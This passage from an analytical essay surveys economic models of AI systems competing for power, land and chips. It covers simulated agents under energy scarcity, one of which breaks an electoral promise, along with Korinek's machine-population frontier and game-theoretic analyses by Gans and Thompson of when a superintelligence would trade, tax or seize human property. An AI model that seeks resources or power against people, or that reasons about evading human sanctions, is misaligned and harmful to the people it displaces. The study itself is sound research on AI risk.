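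Selection would favour acquisitive systems more directly if AI systems controlled their own spending and copying. As a step towards this, Arbel and colleagues propose a company that people own but AI systems run, and that could hold money and computing power in its own name. They expect badly governed companies to squander their resources and fail, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. If the AI managers also decided how much profit to reinvest, the calculation with 100 companies would apply to them. Human owners could slow the process by insisting on dividends, though a company that paid dividends would lose ground to one that didn't.

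### Experiments with agents under scarcity

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested how AI agents behave when resources run short. They ran 24 simulated worlds of up to 25 days, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day and 0.08 each time it called its model, and it shut down permanently at zero. Agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. They could also send messages, give energy away and vote for a leader. Zhang and Shang didn't tell the agents whether to cooperate or compete.

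In a separate world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but gave each other nothing. Their elected leaders could choose packs of shared resources, and took the largest available pack in seven of eight cases.

Once there was work to compete for, the agents started to trade favours and help each other. They made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units, across the 12 worlds of the main comparison, though two of those worlds had none. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little energy for the next daily charge. The transfer made up the shortfall in 32 of those cases, and 30 of the recipients were still running afterwards.

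In half of these worlds, the elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles, while in the other half the software assigned them at random. Leaders with real control assigned more of the work to themselves, and energy became more unequally distributed. But there were fewer days when nobody was assigned a puzzle, and the longest wait for one was shorter. One candidate promised an agent a puzzle in return for its support, but gave the work to others after winning the election. It later admitted breaking the promise.

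Zhang and Shang ran the other 12 worlds to see what caused this behaviour. Removing an instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents helped one another. In four worlds, agents still had an energy score but could carry on as before when it reached zero. They made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises about access to puzzles.

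Those elections are hard to explain by instrumental convergence, because the energy from a puzzle no longer helped an agent do anything. The agents may have competed for puzzles because developers train language models to complete tasks, or because the models learned how elections work from human writing. Similar habits could explain some of the behaviour in the other worlds.

There are also more basic reasons not to draw conclusions about superintelligence. The main comparison had only three worlds for each combination of model and type of leader. The software let agents give energy away but not take it from each other. Agents also couldn't build another power source or find a way to run on less energy.

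The shortage came largely from the agents' limited ability. In the 12 main worlds, they solved only 62 puzzles, or about five per world, and the average agent lasted 11 days. Solving all three puzzles would have produced 70 units a day, and six agents calling their models at the usual rate needed about 29. More capable agents could have kept everyone running by solving more puzzles and sharing the proceeds.

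## Machine populations and the price of scarce inputs

The agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds could earn energy or receive it as a gift, but nobody sold it. In a market economy, the price of electricity depends partly on how much one more unit would add to buyers' output. If intelligence becomes cheap while the inputs it works with stay scarce, buyers can therefore push up the price of power, land or chips even if no machine seeks them for itself.

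### What cheap intelligence does to physical inputs

Better planning makes each lorry more valuable to the haulage company. When its hundred lorries made only 70 deliveries between them, an extra lorry added about 0.7 of a delivery. With perfect planning, an extra lorry adds a whole delivery, so the company should be willing to pay up to 43 per cent more for it.

Kording and Marinescu's production model implies the same for a whole economy. In their equation, the marginal value of physical output is τ(Y/P)^(1−ρ). The table uses τ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P = 1, and assumes that each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds.

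| I | Total output | Value of one more unit of P | Value of one more unit of I | Share of income going to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

As intelligence becomes abundant, adding more of it becomes almost worthless, while physical output becomes more valuable. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline of ρ = −0.67 and τ = 0.2, the value of physical output rises 56-fold, from 0.2 to 11.2.

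Physical inputs should become more expensive even if intelligence can easily replace them. With ρ = 0.5, which makes the sectors substitutes, the value of P rises from 0.5 to 2.75 when I reaches 100, and it keeps rising without limit as I grows. But total output is then about 30 times what it was, so physical goods are easier to afford and their share of income falls to 9 per cent. The value of P stays the same only if the sectors are perfect substitutes.

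High prices also attract new supply. If lorries sell for far more than they cost to make, manufacturers will build more until the price comes down, but nobody can make more land next to a substation. Lasting price increases therefore occur in scarce inputs, meaning those whose supply cannot grow as fast as demand.

This argument holds whatever machines want and whether or not they are superintelligent. The intelligence sector can also raise its output by running more copies of merely competent systems, so a million extra bookkeeping programs could push up the price of physical inputs. The model predicts strong demand for those inputs, but not whether the buyers will be superintelligent systems, people or ordinary companies.

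### Two populations with one supply

The economist Anton Korinek, co-author of the model with bounded and unbounded task complexity, has also modelled machines as a population that competes with people. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In his conference slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) treats the two alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources, such as food for people and electricity for machines, to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. He adds that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness.

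Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously, senses its surroundings and other agents, acts on those surroundings and pursues goals. If a machine earns more than its upkeep and replacement cost, however, its owner has a reason to build another, so the machine population grows even if the machines have no goals.

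A simple version appears in another set of slides, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. The economy makes one good, using labour and a fixed input T, such as land or energy. Output is

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

Here L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed input. Each human needs s_h units of output to survive and raise a replacement, and each machine needs s_m. The populations are steady when total output exactly covers the needs of both. Korinek calls the set of such population combinations a frontier.

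Suppose there are 100 units of land and α is one half. A human has a productivity of 1, and humans and machines each need 1 unit of output. Without machines, the land supports 100 people. The table shows how many people it supports alongside machines that are 1.5 or 4 times as productive as people.

| Machines | People, if machines are 1.5 times as productive | People, if machines are 4 times as productive |
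|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 71 | 132 |
| 100 | 37 | 130 |
| 150 | 0 | 118 |
| 200 | Not sustainable | 100 |
| 400 | Not sustainable | 0 |

The less productive machines crowd people out from the start, although each does more work than a person on the same upkeep. The land is already in full use, so an extra worker adds only half as much as the average worker produces. The first of these machines adds 0.75 units of output and uses 1. The first of the more productive machines adds 2 units and uses 1, which leaves 1 for people. In general, machines can support a larger human population only if (1 − α)A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h. With these numbers, they have to be more than twice as productive as people.

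Even with the better machines, the human population peaks at 133, when there are 67 machines. Each machine beyond that adds less than it uses.

### Who owns the fixed input

Ownership determines where on the frontier an economy ends up. At the peak of 133 people, wages cover a quarter of what each person needs, because the machines have made labour plentiful. The rest comes from rent, since people own all the land. The machines earn exactly their upkeep. Korinek says one could describe them either as human property or as "emancipated but broke".

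Now suppose the machines own some of the land, or companies own it and spend all the rent on more machines. If people still own 56 per cent, the economy settles at 100 people and 200 machines. If they own 26 per cent, it settles at 54 people and 300 machines. If they own none, there are no people and 400 machines, and the economy still works. Korinek uses this case to reject the common idea that an economy needs humans to buy what it produces. Total land rent rises from 50 units when there are no machines to 200 when there are no people.

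Machines could acquire land legally in his framework if they started with some wealth, or if they were more productive or more patient than people and so saved more. He also mentions that they could take it by force or outwit its owners.

If machine productivity keeps rising, Korinek's more general result is that human numbers and the value of human labour both fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

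1. Humans keep all the property, so the economy stays at the human peak.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that human consumption requires.
3. Human labour remains essential for something that machines need.

Horses are Korinek's example of a population that lost its place. Horses and people depended on each other for centuries, until tractors replaced horses on farms. Horses then met none of these conditions: they owned no pasture, people wanted the land, and farmers no longer needed their labour. Korinek suggests giving people a regular subsistence income, reserving some property for them, or steering technology towards a better outcome.

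The model's prediction about human population is its least convincing part. It assumes that a population grows until each member has only what it needs, but people in rich countries have had small families for generations despite incomes far above subsistence. Machines fit the assumption better, because a company can keep buying them as long as they pay for themselves.

The model also puts all machines in one population. But if two companies each owned 200 of the 400 machines, they would bid against each other for the same 100 units of land, so Korinek's reasoning applies to competition between machine systems as well.

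In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) later tried to measure how far the process had gone, using American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Human consumption was 68 per cent of GDP, and investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, was 18 per cent. He thinks the 18 per cent is much too low because companies record most of their spending on intelligent systems as a running cost. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in, so the figure is a poor measure that both misses some absorption by machines and includes some by humans.

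### Hanson's growth model and his race without owners

The economist Robin Hanson reached similar conclusions about wages from a more conventional growth model. He announced an early version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Once computers are cheap enough, intelligent machines also count as labour. The exponents, which measure each input's importance, are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers.

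Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Before intelligent machines arrive, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Afterwards, falling computer prices make labour cheaper too, and output grows by 45 per cent a year. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work. People can still become richer if they keep a constant share of capital. Their wages can also rise if customers insist on human service in some jobs. If such jobs kept a fifth of labour's original importance, output would take 27 months to double instead of 18.

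The number of machines in the model more than doubles each year, while each machine's earnings keep falling. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* recounts a conversation in which Hanson predicted that the few remaining humans might keep a high standard of living while most of our descendants, nearly all of them machines, lived close to subsistence.

Unlike Korinek's model, Hanson's has no explicit fixed input, but its exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. One could attribute the remaining 0.23 to land, though Hanson doesn't. Land rents would then grow as fast as output, at 45 per cent a year.

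Electricity does not appear in his equations. With his numbers, the machine population would grow about 2,900-fold in ten years, and electricity supply would have to grow as much unless each machine came to use far less power. A power shortage would probably slow the growth long before the ten years were up and make power more valuable.

Both models assume that every resource has an owner. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considers what happens when resources are unowned. The paper is about interstellar colonists of any kind and does not discuss AI. The colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, and the first to reach an oasis gets it.

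Suppose each voyage takes 100 years. Colonists who spend 100 years growing at each oasis reach a new one every 200 years, while those who spend only 50 reach one every 150. After 600 years, the faster colonists have reached their fourth oasis and the others their third, which may already be occupied. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier are those who spread as fast as they can, whatever most colonists originally wanted. They can't leave arbitrarily early, because a colony needs resources to launch ships. At the limit, each colony's ships found only one new colony on average.

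Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The race wastes most of its ships, but colonists ignore any resource that takes too long to yield a return, so they can leave vast resources unused in the regions they pass through.

This is a better model of unclaimed resources than of the electricity market, because nearly every field and power station on Earth has an owner. A closer parallel is a first-come, first-served queue for grid connections, which rewards developers for applying before they have firm plans. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

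### Competition for power, chips and memory today

Companies now compete for these inputs on behalf of human owners. Korinek regards technology firms such as Google and Facebook as the closest thing to his artificial agents, because they use growing resources to improve themselves and their shareholders have limited control. But people still set these firms' budgets, so their chip purchases show that managers expect to profit from computing, not that AI systems seek resources for their own goals.

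Spending on server farms has risen sharply since Korinek developed this view. The Darden School of Business reported that technology companies spent $20 billion building them in 2018. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. The 2018 figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones, because capital spending also covers things like Amazon's warehouses, but most of the increase since 2018 clearly went to computing.

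Electricity use has grown less sharply. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 per cent. It expected the specialised servers that mainly run AI to account for almost half of that increase, and cooling, conventional servers and other equipment for the rest. On that projection, AI would not cause a worldwide shortage of electricity by 2030.

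The effects are much larger where data centres cluster. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available at times of high demand. For the year beginning in June 2025, the price rose to about $270 per megawatt per day from $29 the year before, and the total cost rose to $14.7 billion from $2.2 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the total to data centres, not all of which run AI. Power station closures and stricter rules on how much of a gas plant's capacity counts also raised the price.

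A new data centre can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare capacity. If a network costs $100 million a year and carries a billion kilowatt-hours, it costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 250 million kilowatt-hours and the network needs no upgrade, the figure falls to 8 cents. Prices rise when new demand requires new power stations or lines.

Grid queues also have causes older than the AI boom. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than 2,000 gigawatts of power stations and batteries waiting to connect to American grids at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Most projects in such queues never get built. AI has brought many new customers to a system that was already slow to connect new supply.

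The link to AI is clearer for memory chips. AI processors use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the manufacturer Micron has said that these take about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Each wafer that a factory switches from ordinary memory to these stacks therefore yields about a third as much memory. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers, citing demand from AI data centres. People who build their own computers were competing with AI companies for the output of the same factories, and the AI companies could pay more.

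These cases fit the prediction that cheap intelligence makes physical inputs more valuable. They are weaker evidence about how long prices would stay high, because demand can grow faster than supply in any sudden boom. New memory factories and power stations take years to build, so several years of high prices could reflect either a temporary shortage or a lasting one.

### Efficiency and Jevons's paradox

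Efficiency improvements reduce the resources needed for each piece of work. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year. Yet electricity use at its data centres, which also do much other work, rose 27 per cent in 2024.

The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar pattern in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two thirds, and their total coal use then rose tenfold. Cheaper production can increase demand so much that total resource use goes up, an effect now known as Jevons's paradox.

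A more efficient chip can raise or lower total electricity use, depending on how buyers respond to the lower price of work. Suppose a chip does the same work with half the electricity and the price of that work falls by half. Electricity use falls by a quarter if customers buy one and a half times as much work, and rises by a quarter if they buy two and a half times as much.

Whether efficiency saves electricity therefore depends on the kind of work. A company with a fixed number of invoices to process will use less electricity as its software becomes more efficient. In Tullock's contest, which can describe a lawsuit, equal rivals spend the same amount however cheap effort becomes, so if they spend it all on electricity, more efficient chips leave total use unchanged. Open-ended work, such as searching for new drugs, might use more electricity as each attempt gets cheaper. If spending shifts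 from invoices towards lawsuits and research, efficiency will save less electricity than it has in the past.

When a given level of ability gets cheaper, customers need less hardware only if they don't switch to more capable systems or run many more copies.

### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

An energy shortage might also prevent the competition, by making superintelligence impossible to run. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built with present semiconductor technology would need far more power than any country can generate. They estimate its power use by multiplying the power a brain uses, the inefficiency of computers relative to brains, the number of brains to outdo, and how far the machine has to exceed them.

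The human brain uses 12 watts. One estimate of how much less efficient computers are uses the Blue Brain Project, a detailed simulation of brain tissue. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million mouse neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Simulating a human brain at the same speed would take 2.7 gigawatts, and doing it in real time would take about 30,000 times as much power. The estimate also assumes that a superintelligence needs three times the capacity of a human brain, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

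Outdoing one human brain would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the electricity generating capacity of the United States. Outdoing all eight billion people together would take 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's total output.

Stiefel and Coggan use an inefficiency factor of 900 million, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million. Correcting this error lowers the estimate for one brain to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 200 times American generating capacity.

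The more serious problem is their assumption that a machine must do as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. They reply that simpler artificial neurons won't suffice, but allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the computation by a factor of 1,000. That would lower the corrected estimate for one brain to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity, which is enormous but no longer impossible. They reach their much larger figure for outdoing all of humanity by assuming that a superintelligence must replace everybody at once, which its usual definition does not require.

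Other estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower. By some of them, an H100 chip performs about as many calculations a second as a brain, though it uses up to 700 watts, about 60 times as much power. Nobody knows which estimate is right, but AI systems have already been more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations without simulating neurons. Stiefel and Coggan do not accept success in limited domains as proof of human-level intelligence, but such success shows that at least some demanding mental work needs far less computation than a brain simulation.

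Efficiency can also improve. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and suggest copying the brain's methods. The brain runs on 12 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible at that power. If chips became twice as efficient every two years, the corrected figure for one brain would fall to 1 per cent of present American capacity in about 29 years, even without simplifying the simulation.

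Such improvements would allow more systems to run but wouldn't necessarily reduce their total power use. American generating capacity is about 1.2 terawatts. If it supplied nothing else, it could run 1,200 superintelligent systems that needed a gigawatt each, or 1.2 billion that needed a kilowatt each. Even with 1.2 billion systems running, their owners might still bid for more power.

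## Trade, agreement or seizure between systems of unequal power

Systems that need the same power station might bid for it, agree to share it or take it by force. If they respect property rights, they compete in an ordinary market, and people can keep what they own. If one is strong enough to ignore those rights, the outcome depends on whether it gains more by trading with others or by taking what they have.

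### Comparative advantage

A machine that does everything better than people can still gain by trading with them. Suppose a machine and a person can both grow potatoes and repair solar panels.

| | Potatoes grown in a day | Panels repaired in a day | Potatoes given up to repair one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10,000 kg | 100 | 100 kg |
| Person | 10 kg | 10 | 1 kg |

The machine is a thousand times better than the person at growing potatoes but only ten times better at repairing panels. If they trade at 50 kg of potatoes per repaired panel, the person can spend a day repairing ten panels and receive 500 kg instead of growing 10 kg. The machine hands over 500 kg but grows another 1,000 kg in the time it saves. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs, because the person gives up fewer potatoes per repair than the machine does.

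The machine gains from trade only because its time is limited. Suppose its owner can run a second machine that repairs 100 panels a day for 20 kg of potatoes, or 0.2 kg per panel. A person who repairs ten panels a day and needs 3 kg of potatoes a day to live has to charge at least 0.3 kg per panel, so the owner will choose the second machine.

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI but doesn't limit humans, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. Steve Newman's reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points to an exception that Smith allows, in which humans and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. A shortage of chips helps workers because it keeps machine time expensive and people can live without chips,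 but a shortage of land or energy could raise the cost of staying alive.

### When land is worth more than labour

Suppose growing one person's food takes 2,000 square metres of land. If that land receives 2.8 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre each day, solar panels that convert a fifth of it would produce about 409,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A company that could earn 1 cent from each kilowatt-hour, after paying for its panels and computers, would pay up to about $4,000 a year for the land, and a person who earns $30,000 could outbid it. If the company could earn 10 cents, it would pay up to about $41,000, which is more than the person earns. The person could still have a comparative advantage in repairing the company's panels, but the wage would no longer buy enough food.

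Matthew Barnett makes the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. His model, like Korinek's population model, includes a fixed input, which in his case is land. Output is A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is technology, L is human and machine labour, K is capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2. If labour and capital both grow 32-fold while land and technology stay the same, output grows only 16-fold, so wages halve. Technology would have to double over the same period to keep wages steady.

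Barnett thinks rapid innovation could keep wages above subsistence for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

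Workers could also lose access to equipment. *Wages under superintelligence* argues, under simplified assumptions, that people will be unable to afford capital if a superintelligence uses it more productively in every task. For example, if a person with a tractor produces $300 of crops a day and a superintelligence with the same tractor produces $1,000, the superintelligence can always pay more to rent it, and the person has to work by hand. One reader replied that people could form separate economies, as the Amish do. That would work only if they had land and could refuse to sell it, or if a government reserved some for them.

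All of this can happen through voluntary trade. As in Korinek's model, people who own land are much safer than people who live on wages, because they can collect the $41,000 in rent and buy food grown elsewhere. But they are safe only as long as the machines, or whoever controls them, respect property.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares that plentiful energy elsewhere in the solar system would not be enough to protect the Earth. He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so the system would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77,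 but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would save the Earth either. A seller can get $77 from Arnault for a biscuit only if he wants it that much and can't get one for less. Similarly, people would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce something the system values more than what it could make with the same light. He accepts the theory of comparative advantage but notes that it assumes every worker goes on existing. Like Korinek, he points to horses, whose work wasn't always worth their hay once cars arrived. Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system could freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun, even if it had no use for anything on the planet.

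Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light can also be a reason not to seize it. If seizing it carried even a one in a billion chance of a conflict in which the system lost everything, the expected loss would be more than twice the gain. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* doubts that killing humans would have no downside for the system. Others reply that a system with advanced nanotechnology could do it before anyone could respond.

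The share of 4.5 parts in 10 billion applies to a system that already controls nearly all of the Sun's output. A new system has no Dyson sphere, and almost everything within its reach is on Earth. At that stage, it would have much more to gain by seizing Earth's resources, but people would also have a better chance of stopping it.

Another reply is that superintelligent systems might care about people a little. Paul Christiano and another AI researcher, Carl Shulman, take this seriously, and several commenters complain that Yudkowsky ignores it. Suppose a system spent one part in a trillion of the Sun's output on people. That is about 1/450 of the sunlight that now reaches Earth, so the planet would freeze. But it is still about 380 trillion watts, nearly 500 times the 800 billion watts that eight billion human bodies use. If the system turned 1 per cent of that energy into food, it could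 feed everyone in artificial shelters.

Yudkowsky himself says that people need so little that a system that wanted to keep them alive could do so even in a small solar system. The disagreement is therefore about what the systems will value. One commenter on the LessWrong version warns that a slight concern for people could also take a form they would hate, because a system with traces of human kindness might also have traces of the human enjoyment of power over others.

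### A model in which trade stops

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people and much more powerful AI agents don't trade with each other, even though nobody can steal.

Each agent divides its money between itself and the others in fixed proportions. A spending matrix, P, records these proportions, with a column for each buyer and a row for each seller, so each column adds to 1. If x lists how much money each agent has now, Px lists how much each has in the next period. A second matrix gives the utility, or benefit, that each buyer gets per dollar spent with each seller. Agents care only about their average utility in the very long run.

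Suppose there are two agents, A and B. Agent A gets utility a from each dollar it spends on its own production and b from each dollar it spends on B's. It spends a share p of its money on B, and B spends a share q on A. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, and its utility is

q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q)

The table shows A's utility when B spends everything on A (q = 1) and a is 1.

| Share of A's money spent on B | A's share of all money | Utility if b = 1.5 | Utility if b = 2 | Utility if b = 3 |
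|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 67% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| All | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own spending. An agent that buys everything from the other ends up with half the money instead of all of it, so each dollar has to bring at least twice as much utility. Not trading is always an equilibrium, because an agent that buys from a partner who never buys back eventually runs out of money.

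Trade can therefore fail even when it would help both sides. Suppose each starts with half the money and gets 1.5 units of utility from every dollar it spends on the other. Without trade, each gets 0.5. If they bought everything from each other, each would get 0.75, but either could do better by keeping its money while the other spent. A contract binding both would solve the problem.

Theorem 6 concerns two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, and assumes that every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. An AI agent that buys from a human could switch that spending to itself, which would raise both its utility per dollar and its share of the money. AI agents therefore buy nothing from humans. Humans who kept buying from AI agents would lose all their money in the long run, so they stop buying from them too.

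This result depends on fixed prices. Suppose the person in the potato example charges 200 kg for a repair that the machine could do itself by giving up 100 kg. The machine won't buy any repairs, but the person has a reason to lower the price as their savings run out. At 50 kg, the machine gets two repairs for the 100 kg it would give up to do one itself, so Theorem 6's assumption no longer holds. The doubling condition holds for both sides, because the person gets 50 kg for a repair that takes them as long as growing 1 kg.

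The doubling condition also depends on fixed prices. In the model, an agent with twice as much money gets twice as much benefit from its own production. But a farmer with twice as much cash can't grow twice as many potatoes with the same land and labour. If one agent accumulated most of the money, other agents' prices would tend to fall, giving that agent more reason to buy from them. With flexible prices, trade should need only some gain for each side, not a doubling.

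The conclusion still holds with flexible prices if people can't lower theirs far enough. If a person has to charge 0.3 kg per repair to avoid starving and a second machine costs only 0.2 kg per repair, trade stops. Cai and colleagues leave discounting, a growing money supply and different kinds of products for future work. Despite its title, their paper doesn't support the sufficiency claim either. It assumes the powerful agents make better products, which are useless to people only because people can't keep paying for them.

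### The strongest agent in the jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) studies an economy without property rights. He adapts the "jungle" model of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents differ in strength and a stronger one can take everything from a weaker one. The model assumes that using power consumes no resources and that the weak can't form coalitions. An AI stronger than every human takes everything if it can always use more resources, but if it is satiated before then, people keep what is left.

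Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. It can rob the weakest people first and use the proceeds to become strong enough to rob others. Suppose ten people have $10 each, and becoming strong enough to rob the weakest n of them costs n² dollars in total. The AI gains most by robbing five people, which brings in $50 and costs $25. Robbing a sixth would bring in another $10 but cost another $11. If the cost were instead $4 per person, it would rob all ten. In this version, the AI takes everything only if gaining the power to rob each additional person, up to the strongest, costs less than that person has.

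Gans argues that an AI might not seek power even when gaining it would take few resources. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, so to become more powerful, it must create one that specialises in gaining power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips therefore has the same control problem as its human designers, because the specialist would become stronger than its creator and could take the metal needed for paperclips for its own purposes. The paperclip AI therefore creates research assistants, which it can control, but no specialists in power.

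Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over anything it seizes. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had enough power and would keep using resources to gain more. He admits that his argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, and he leaves the question of whether it can to AI researchers and philosophers.

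The argument is also weaker when several AIs compete. Suppose the paperclip AI expects only a 20 per cent chance of keeping its factories if it creates a specialist. If it refrains, it keeps them unless a rival creates one. It should refrain if it thinks a rival is less than 80 per cent likely to do so, but above that, refraining makes it more likely to lose the factories.

Gans concludes that AIs that restrain themselves in this way will get all their resources through voluntary trade, so they can't make people worse off. That doesn't follow if people rent the land that feeds them, because a company that outbids a tenant for the 2,000 square metres harms the tenant without taking anything by force.

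### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare would refrain from taking everything. He assumes that it can control any AIs it creates. His example is a system that makes paperclips and wants zinc that people own. He considers four cases, and people are generally worse off in each than in the one before.

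In the first case, people can punish a system for theft, for example by cutting off its electricity. The threat is credible only if punishing the system costs them less than accepting the loss. If the stolen zinc is worth $10 million, and recovering it and punishing the system would cost $2 million, the system should expect punishment and buy the zinc. If recovery and punishment would cost $20 million, the system can steal the zinc without expecting to be punished.

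In the second case, the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move some of their production there. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". A system that takes everything drives people away, so it may do better by taking only part of what they produce each year. In the third case, people have nowhere to go, but they have little reason to produce more if the system takes everything, so it may tax them instead, as a sensible dictator would.

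The same condition applies in both cases. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taking only a part. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. It takes only a part if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is $100 million and s is $20 million. The table shows how patient the system has to be for different values of T. The last column expresses this condition as a rate of return. If the system can earn more than this rate elsewhere, it does better by taking everything now.

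| Yearly amount from taking a part (T) | Lowest δ at which it takes only a part | Highest return available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 0.25 | 300% a year |
| $60 million | 0.50 | 100% a year |
| $30 million | 0.875 | 14% a year |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but its patience also depends on what it can do with resources today. If machines could build an economy that doubled every year, as some of the growth calculations suggest, $1 million would become $2 million in a year, so even an immortal system would have a reason to discount next year's taxes by half. With those returns, it would take everything in the table's last row. Returns will fall once growth runs into physical limits, but that may come too late for people who lose their property during the boom.

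In the fourth case, the system has only one chance to take anything, so future taxes don't restrain it. People can still protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from trade, I is its gain from ignoring people, and β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If trade is worth $10 million to the system and ignoring people is worth $8 million, β must be at least 0.8.

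For the worst outcome, Thompson concludes, three conditions have to hold together:

1. People can't impose credible sanctions.
2. They can't leave.
3. The system is short-sighted.

He warns that designing AI to care only about the near future could therefore backfire. Some safety researchers favour such designs because a short-sighted system should have less reason to seek power or resist being turned off.

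These conditions are much less reassuring if human output stops being worth taking. Thompson argues that it will stay valuable because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence could produce zinc faster than people, but it might prefer to spend its time on harder engineering. This argument holds while machine time is scarce. If the system can easily add mining robots, it may value the land more than the people who work on it.

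Suppose people pay $60 million a year in taxes (T = 60), but robots could earn the system $90 million a year from the same land (s = 90). Taking everything still brings in $100 million at first (S = 100). The condition becomes 10δ ≥ 40, so δ would have to be at least 4. It can't exceed 1, so no amount of patience would protect the people, and a more patient system would gain even more by replacing them. Paying in advance doesn't help either if taking the land is worth more than anything people could produce on it.

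Credible sanctions would still work, because they depend on the harm people can do, not on what people produce. Being able to leave helps only if a rival wants people enough to give them somewhere to live. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient system would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit any damage it causes. But a system that needs no workers may still want land, and people may then have nothing to offer that is worth more to it than the land they live on.

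### Agreements between machine systems

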